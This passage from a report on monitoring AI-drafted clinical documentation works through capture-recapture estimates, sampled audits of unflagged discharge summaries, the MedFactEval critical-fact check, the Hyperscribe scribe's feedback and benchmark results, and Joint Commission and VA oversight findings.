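The finding about preventable injuries also applies only partly to AI-generated text. Treating physicians recognized more of these injuries because they knew how the care had gone wrong, but a reviewer can recognize a false sentence without knowing why the model wrote it. However, Mrs. Hale's ibuprofen is missing from the chart, as a physician's unrecorded mistake would be, so a reviewer who has only the chart can't know about it.

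### Estimating the errors that both missed

The overlap between two blinded reviewers' findings gives a rough estimate of how many errors both missed. Researchers could apply the same method, called capture-recapture, to treating clinicians and later reviewers. Ecologists use it to estimate fish populations by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next.

Suppose treating clinicians find 20 errors in a set of drafts and independent reviewers find 30, of which 10 are the same. The reviewers found half of the clinicians' errors, so their 30 should be about half of the total:

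clinicians' errors × reviewers' errors / shared errors = 20 × 30 / 10 = 60.

The two groups together found 40 different errors (20 + 30 − 10), and both missed an estimated 20 others. The same calculation for the 1993 hospital study, again assuming one event per patient, gives 89 × 85 / 41, or about 185 adverse events. The physicians and the record review together found 133, so both would have missed about 52.

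The calculation assumes that the errors the clinicians found are no easier for the reviewers to find than the other errors, which is rarely true. Suppose the drafts contain 50 easy errors and 100 hard ones, and each group finds 80% of the easy errors and 10% of the hard ones.

| | Easy errors | Hard errors | All errors together |
|---|---|---|---|
| True number | 50 | 100 | 150 |
| Clinicians find | 40 | 10 | 50 |
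| Reviewers find | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Both find | 32 | 1 | 33 |
| Capture-recapture estimate | 50 | 100 | 76 |

The combined estimate is about half the true number. The two groups found 67 different errors between them, and a hospital would conclude that they had missed about nine, when in fact they missed 83. Almost all the errors that both groups found were easy ones, so the large overlap makes the reviews look more thorough than they were.

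Separate estimates for easy and hard errors would be correct in this example. In practice, researchers could at least separate omissions from wrong statements. But in the example, the estimate for hard errors depends on a single error that both reviews found, and a second such error would cut the estimate from 100 to 50.

The estimate can also be too high. Suppose the hospitalist who takes over Mrs. Hale's care on her last morning corrects the apixaban date, adds the ibuprofen and changes the doctor for the blood count. A later reviewer with only the chart finds the two contradictory ulcers, the apixaban date, the missing lung nodule and the invented appointment. The hospitalist found three errors and the reviewer found four, with only the date in common, so the estimate is 3 × 4 / 1 = 12 errors. The draft has only six, and together they found them all.

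The overlap was small because each knew things that the other did not. This may also have happened in the study of drug injuries. Chart review and the computer program had so few findings in common that the formula gives about 1,440 injuries, more than twice the 617 that the researchers found. The researchers may have missed some injuries, but a program that reacts to orders and a person who reads notes are probably good at finding different ones, which would make the estimate too high.

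With AI drafts, both problems are likely to occur at once. Obvious errors would make the estimate too low, and the difference between what clinicians and reviewers know would make it too high. Nobody can tell from the three numbers alone which effect is stronger.

False alarms and inconsistent matching make the estimate less certain. If 10 of the reviewers' 30 reported errors were false alarms, and the clinicians had flagged none of those 10, the estimate should have been 40 instead of 60. Someone also has to decide which findings describe the same error. Wrong doses are easy to match, but a clinician may write "follow-up incomplete" where a reviewer writes "lung nodule missing". With 7 matches instead of 10, the estimate rises from 60 to 86, and with 13 it falls to 46.

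Both groups would also have to check the same unedited drafts without seeing each other's findings. If the reviewers saw the clinicians' corrections, they would find more of the errors the clinicians had already caught, and the larger overlap would lower the estimate.

Overlap cannot account for errors that neither group can see, such as Mrs. Hale's outdated amlodipine dose if her physician never calls the pharmacy.

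## Monitoring that combines clinician feedback with sampled audits

In a two-stage scheme, clinicians report problems during routine use, and reviewers then audit every flagged draft and a random sample of the rest. A hospital can use the random sample to estimate undetected errors more directly than it could with capture-recapture, which is unreliable for this purpose.

### Auditing the drafts nobody flagged

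Suppose clinicians receive 1,000 drafts and flag 50 as containing a clinically relevant error. Reviewers read all 50 and confirm the error in 40. They also read a random sample of 100 from the other 950 and find such an error in five.

| | Drafts | Drafts audited | Faulty drafts found | Estimated faulty drafts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 50 | 50 | 40 | 40 |
| Not flagged | 950 | 100 | 5 | 47.5 |
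| All | 1,000 | 150 | 45 | 87.5 |

Five in 100 is 5%, and 5% of 950 is 47.5. Adding the 40 faulty drafts that clinicians flagged gives an estimated total of 87.5, or 8.75% of the 1,000 drafts. Clinicians flagged about 46% of that total. A hospital that relied on confirmed flags alone would have put the rate at 4%.

The estimate is rough because each faulty draft in the random sample represents 9.5 drafts. The 95% confidence interval for five errors in 100 is about 1.6% to 11.3%, or 16 to 107 faulty drafts among the 950. The total number of faulty drafts could therefore be from 56 to 147, and clinicians could have flagged from 27% to 71% of them. Auditing 400 unflagged drafts instead of 100 would more than halve the range.

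The 46% measures how often clinicians report faulty drafts, but they may also correct drafts without reporting them. To count those corrections, reviewers need the signed version as well as the draft. Suppose clinicians had silently corrected three of the five faulty drafts in the random sample. By the same arithmetic, they would have corrected about 28.5 drafts without reporting them and signed 19 with the error still there. If they also corrected everything they flagged, they would have fixed 78% of the faulty drafts while reporting only 46%. The estimate of 19 is based on only two sampled drafts, so the true number could be as low as 2 or as high as 67.

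The audit's accuracy also depends on which errors reviewers can detect. If they recognize only 80% of the faulty drafts in the random sample, about 59 of the 950 unflagged drafts are faulty, and clinicians flagged only 40% of all faulty drafts. Reviewers may also have been wrong to reject some of the ten flags. A physician who flags Mrs. Hale's draft for leaving out the ibuprofen is right, but a reviewer would find nothing in the chart to support the flag. Reviewers should therefore ask the clinician what a flag was based on before rejecting it.

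Reviewers may also search harder for errors if they know that a clinician has complained. A hospital can avoid this by mixing flagged and unflagged drafts and showing the clinician's comment only after the reviewer has recorded a first judgment.

Random samples are inefficient for finding rare dangers. If two of the 950 unflagged drafts could kill a patient, an audit of 100 has only a one-in-five chance of including either. Reviewers can improve the odds by sampling more heavily where an error would do most damage, as long as they correct for this afterwards. Suppose 150 of the 950 patients take blood thinners, and reviewers read 50 of their drafts and 50 of the other 800. They find six faulty drafts in the first group and two in the second:

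150 × 6/50 + 800 × 2/50 = 18 + 32 = 50 faulty drafts.

Treating the 100 as one ordinary random sample would give 76, because the patients on blood thinners are overrepresented.

### Reviewing only the alarming reports

TechTarget reported that at Stanford, a rating of likely moderate harm triggered an immediate review of that one draft. Such a review may protect the patient, but it leaves most questions about safety unanswered.

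| What reviewers read (of 1,000 drafts) | Are the flags right? | How many drafts are faulty? | What share do clinicians flag? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the most alarming reports | Known for those reports | Unknown | Unknown |
| All 50 flagged drafts | 40 of 50 | At least 40 | Unknown |
| A random 150, whether flagged or not | Rough estimate from 7 or 8 flagged drafts | Estimate | Rough estimate from about 13 faulty drafts |
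| All 50 flagged drafts and a random 100 of the rest | 40 of 50 | Estimate | Estimate |

The last two schemes require the same amount of reading and estimate the total about equally well. The two-stage scheme also checks every flag, so the hospital can both investigate complaints and measure the error rate.

Stanford could have combined clinician feedback with audits in the pilot by reading all 12 drafts that physicians thought potentially harmful, a sample of the 88 they rated harmless, and a sample of drafts from the 284 discharges without a rating. The sample of unrated drafts would have been the most informative, because the missing ratings made the worst-case bounds so wide. If reviewers had read drafts from 70 of the unrated discharges and found potential for harm in seven, the rate among all 284 would probably be between 4% and 20%.

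### Naming the important facts first

In a sampled audit, most drafts never reach a second reader. Grolleau and colleagues proposed a check that could run on every draft while the patient is still in the hospital. The treating clinician lists a few critical facts that the summary must contain, and MedFactEval immediately shows her whether the draft includes or contradicts each one, as judged by a jury of language models. They planned to use this check in the Stanford pilot, but the pilot's published safety results come from the physicians' own ratings.

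Physicians in the retrospective test could take the facts from a finished summary, but in live use none exists yet, so the clinician has to decide what matters using her own knowledge and the chart.

The proposal does not specify whether the clinician should name the facts before she reads the draft, but there is a strong case for doing so. A fluent draft suggests which points are important, and a clinician who has just read it may list those. If she writes her list first, the draft cannot influence it. The list also gives a later auditor a record of some of what she knew.

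Suppose Mrs. Hale's physician talks to her on the last morning and, before opening the draft, lists three facts: she should restart apixaban in 14 days, arrange a CT scan for the lung nodule, and avoid ibuprofen. The jury should report that the draft contradicts the first and omits the other two.

Two errors remain undetected because nobody named the change of doctor for the blood count and the invented cardiology appointment contradicts none of the three facts. A hospitalist who took over that morning might not have named the nodule either. Grolleau and colleagues acknowledge that the method cannot detect the omission of a fact nobody specified, and recommend using it alongside broader evaluation. They kept the number of facts small so the task would fit into a busy day.

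In the study, physicians could also start from candidate facts that a language model suggested. This saves typing but loses part of the benefit of naming facts first. A model that omits the nodule from the draft may also omit it from its suggestions. And a message that all three facts are present could lead the physician to skim the rest of the draft, where the remaining errors are.

If clinicians named facts for every draft, or for a random sample of drafts, a hospital could track the share of those facts that the drafts omit. This share would not depend on who chose to send feedback, but it would still vary with which facts clinicians named, since a diagnosis is usually easier for a model to include than a conditional plan for follow-up.

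### A scribe whose feedback improved

*End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitoring scheme already in use for Hyperscribe, an AI scribe that Canvas Medical built into its electronic health record (EHR). Hyperscribe transcribes the recording of a visit, extracts instructions from the transcript, and converts them into structured entries such as a diagnosis or a medication order. Clinicians can comment during or after a visit, and the company's team investigates the comments.

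The team analyzed 107 entries from September to December 2025. Some raised more than one issue.

| Theme | Entries (of 107) |
|---|---|
| Failure to produce the right chart entries, such as a plan of only one sentence | 42 (39.3%) |
| Praise | 26 (24.3%) |
| Trouble with controls, such as stopping a paused recording | 22 (20.6%) |
| Too much or too little detail | 18 (16.8%) |
| Statements attributed to the wrong person | 8 (7.5%) |

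In one case the scribe recorded a father's psychiatric problems as the patient's own. The team traced this to vague instructions about who was speaking, rewrote them and switched to a speech recognition service that was better at telling speakers apart.

Error reports fell from 78.6% of the feedback in September to 30.0% in December, while positive comments rose from 14.3% to 45.0%. Shah and colleagues interpret this as evidence that their fixes worked. Most of the researchers work for Canvas Medical or helped evaluate the scribe, and the company funded the study.

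These percentages are shares of the feedback, and they could change without any change in the notes. Shah and colleagues do not give the number of entries, users or visits for each month. The smallest whole numbers that fit the percentages are 11 error reports among 14 entries in September and 6 among 20 in December. But 12 among 40 in December would also fit, and would mean that error reports rose slightly in number while praise grew much faster.

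A change in who responds could also produce the whole shift. In a hypothetical case, critics of the scribe always use 90% of their comments to report errors, and enthusiasts always use 20%. If critics wrote 84% of the comments in September and 14% in December, error reports would fall from 79% to 30% of comments without any improvement in the scribe. With 14 to 20 comments a month, a change that large could come from a few people giving up on the tool or tiring of the form. Shah and colleagues accept that the feedback may overrepresent engaged "power users." They also argue that the steady volume of feedback suggests users had not lost interest, but the volume could also have stayed steady if enthusiasts replaced critics.

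Some evidence suggests that the fixes reduced complaints. Complaints about the wrong speaker dropped to two after the team changed the instructions, and complaints about thin plans almost disappeared after a November release. A change in which clinicians responded would not obviously remove the particular complaints the engineers had worked on, though it could if one or two clinicians had made most of them. The team also resolved some complaints without changing the software. Its recorded outcomes include six product improvements and seven cases of "customer education," in which staff explained that the scribe was working as designed. A clinician who accepts that explanation stops complaining even though her notes have not changed.

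The company's benchmark is a better test because it uses the same 823 cases for every version, regardless of who sends feedback. Clinicians wrote criteria for what a good note on each case should contain, and a language model scored the scribe's notes against these and machine-written criteria. Over seven versions, the median score rose from 84% to about 95%. The first four versions, which included changes to prompts and structure, all scored between 83% and 84%. The jump came with the fifth, when the team switched to newer underlying models. Shah and colleagues conclude that the models probably contributed more than their own engineering.

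The scribe therefore probably improved, but the feedback percentages do not measure how much, and the clinicians' complaints may not have been the main reason. Comparing comments only from clinicians who responded in both September and December would partly solve this problem. Auditing a random sample of notes from each month would solve more of it, because the audit would not depend on clinicians' willingness to comment.

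Percentages also give every comment the same weight. Shah and colleagues' examples of problems that needed longer investigation include one patient's data contaminating another's, with an unclear cause. One such report matters more than a dozen about short plans, so a hospital should investigate it immediately, regardless of the monthly trend.

### Records, forms and reviewer time

To audit a draft, a hospital has to keep three texts: the unedited draft, the sources as they were when the model read them, and the signed version. Auditors can compare the draft with the sources to find the model's errors, and with the signed version to see what the clinician corrected. A link to the current chart is not enough, because staff may have added or amended notes since. The hospital also needs to record which model and instructions produced the draft, or it may average the error rates of two tools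 without noticing.

Hyperscribe's optional audit logs store the model's instructions and responses at every stage, so the team can determine whether a wrong entry began in the transcript or in a later step. The recording is the most important source for auditing an AI scribe, and a hospital that deletes it can no longer check the transcript.

Feedback forms could be more useful if they asked about safety directly. Dai and colleagues recommend more structure to focus comments on safety risks. A short form could ask:

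- Did you find anything that could have changed the patient's care?
- What was it, and did you correct it?
- Did you know this from the chart, from the patient or from somewhere else?

An auditor could use the answer to the last question to decide where to look. The form should also let a clinician record that she checked the draft and found nothing wrong, or that she did not have time to check it. Requiring an answer for a random one in 20 drafts would burden clinicians less than requiring one for every draft, and the hospital could follow up on the few that went unanswered.

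Reviewer time is the main resource an audit requires. The 20 clinicians who wrote criteria for Hyperscribe's benchmark estimated a median of 18 minutes per case. At that pace, one reviewer would need 45 hours for the 150 drafts in the example. But the clinicians logged a total of 919 hours, or about 33 minutes for each of the 1,646 sets of criteria the company used. This average is higher because the total includes training and discarded work. At about 33 minutes per draft, the audit would take 84 hours. Auditors would not have to compare several notes and write criteria, as these clinicians did, but they may have more to read. Half of the benchmark's transcripts were no longer than 419 words, while checking a discharge summary may require reading a week of hospital notes.

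Auditors who check the summary against the chart still cannot find Mrs. Hale's outdated amlodipine dose. For a small random sample of patients, a nurse or pharmacist could call a few days after discharge, ask what the patient is taking, and compare the answer with the signed summary and the pharmacy's record. Someone could also ask the receiving doctor what she plans to do next and whether she had to call the hospital for missing information. If her plan leaves out the CT scan, the summary has failed even if she was satisfied with it. These calls would have to happen soon enough to protect the patient.

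### What official bodies ask for

In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group, published *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)*. The guidance recommends regular monitoring after a tool goes into use, with clear channels for reporting problems to the vendor and learning of updates that might require an extra check. It does not specify how many outputs to check or whether to choose them at random.

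Under the guidance, how often a hospital checks a tool depends on risk. Tools that inform clinical decisions need more frequent checks, while those that "simply help with administrative or documentation tasks can be checked periodically." A drafted discharge summary is documentation, but it can also inform clinical decisions, since a doctor who reads "Restart apixaban in 4 days" may act on it. The guidance also tells hospitals to consider how close a tool is to decisions about care and what could go wrong. By those criteria, discharge summaries should get the more frequent checks.

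The Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI recommend that hospitals record AI-related events in their existing incident systems and share them voluntarily with an independent organization. They call this "blinded" reporting because it conceals the identities of the hospital and the patient. Hospitals could learn from these reports that they share a problem, but voluntary reports cannot establish how common it is. The Joint Commission has since introduced a voluntary certification in responsible AI use, according to the trade magazine 24x7.

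The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) is an example of a health system that cannot identify its AI-generated text. VA staff can use two general-purpose chat tools, VA GPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, with patient information and copy the output into the medical record. In its *Review of VHA's Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (January 2026), the VA Office of Inspector General warned that the VA's health service had no formal mechanism to identify, track or resolve the risks, and argued that without one it could not detect patterns or learn from feedback. The review was a preliminary memorandum and made no recommendations.

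The VA Office of Inspector General's final report, *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (June 2026), states that of 135 prompts staff had shared in an internal app, 56 were for writing clinical notes and 17 for summarizing. Inspectors also searched the VA's patient safety reporting system, which receives about 180,000 submissions a year, and found no mention of AI. This is weak evidence that the tools are safe. The official responsible for AI at the VA's patient safety center explained that staff may classify an incident by what happened to the patient and never identify the tool's role. The VA also could not tell which notes AI had helped write, so nobody could go back and review them.

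The VA classified its AI scribe as "high-impact," which requires testing before use, continued monitoring and human oversight. It did not classify its chat tools this way, although staff used them for similar work. VA leaders compared the chat tools to search engines, but the VA Office of Inspector General rejected the comparison because the tools write new text that can go into a patient's record.

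The final report recommends that the VA define permitted clinical uses of the chat tools, consider applying the scribe's safeguards to them, and include AI in its existing patient safety programs, with staff training on reporting. The VA accepted the first recommendation in principle and the other two in full, with a target date of April 2027. It also plans to add an AI category to its reporting system, which will make reports easier to count once somebody suspects that AI was involved. To audit a random sample of notes in which nobody suspected AI involvement, the VA would also have to mark AI-generated text when it enters the record.
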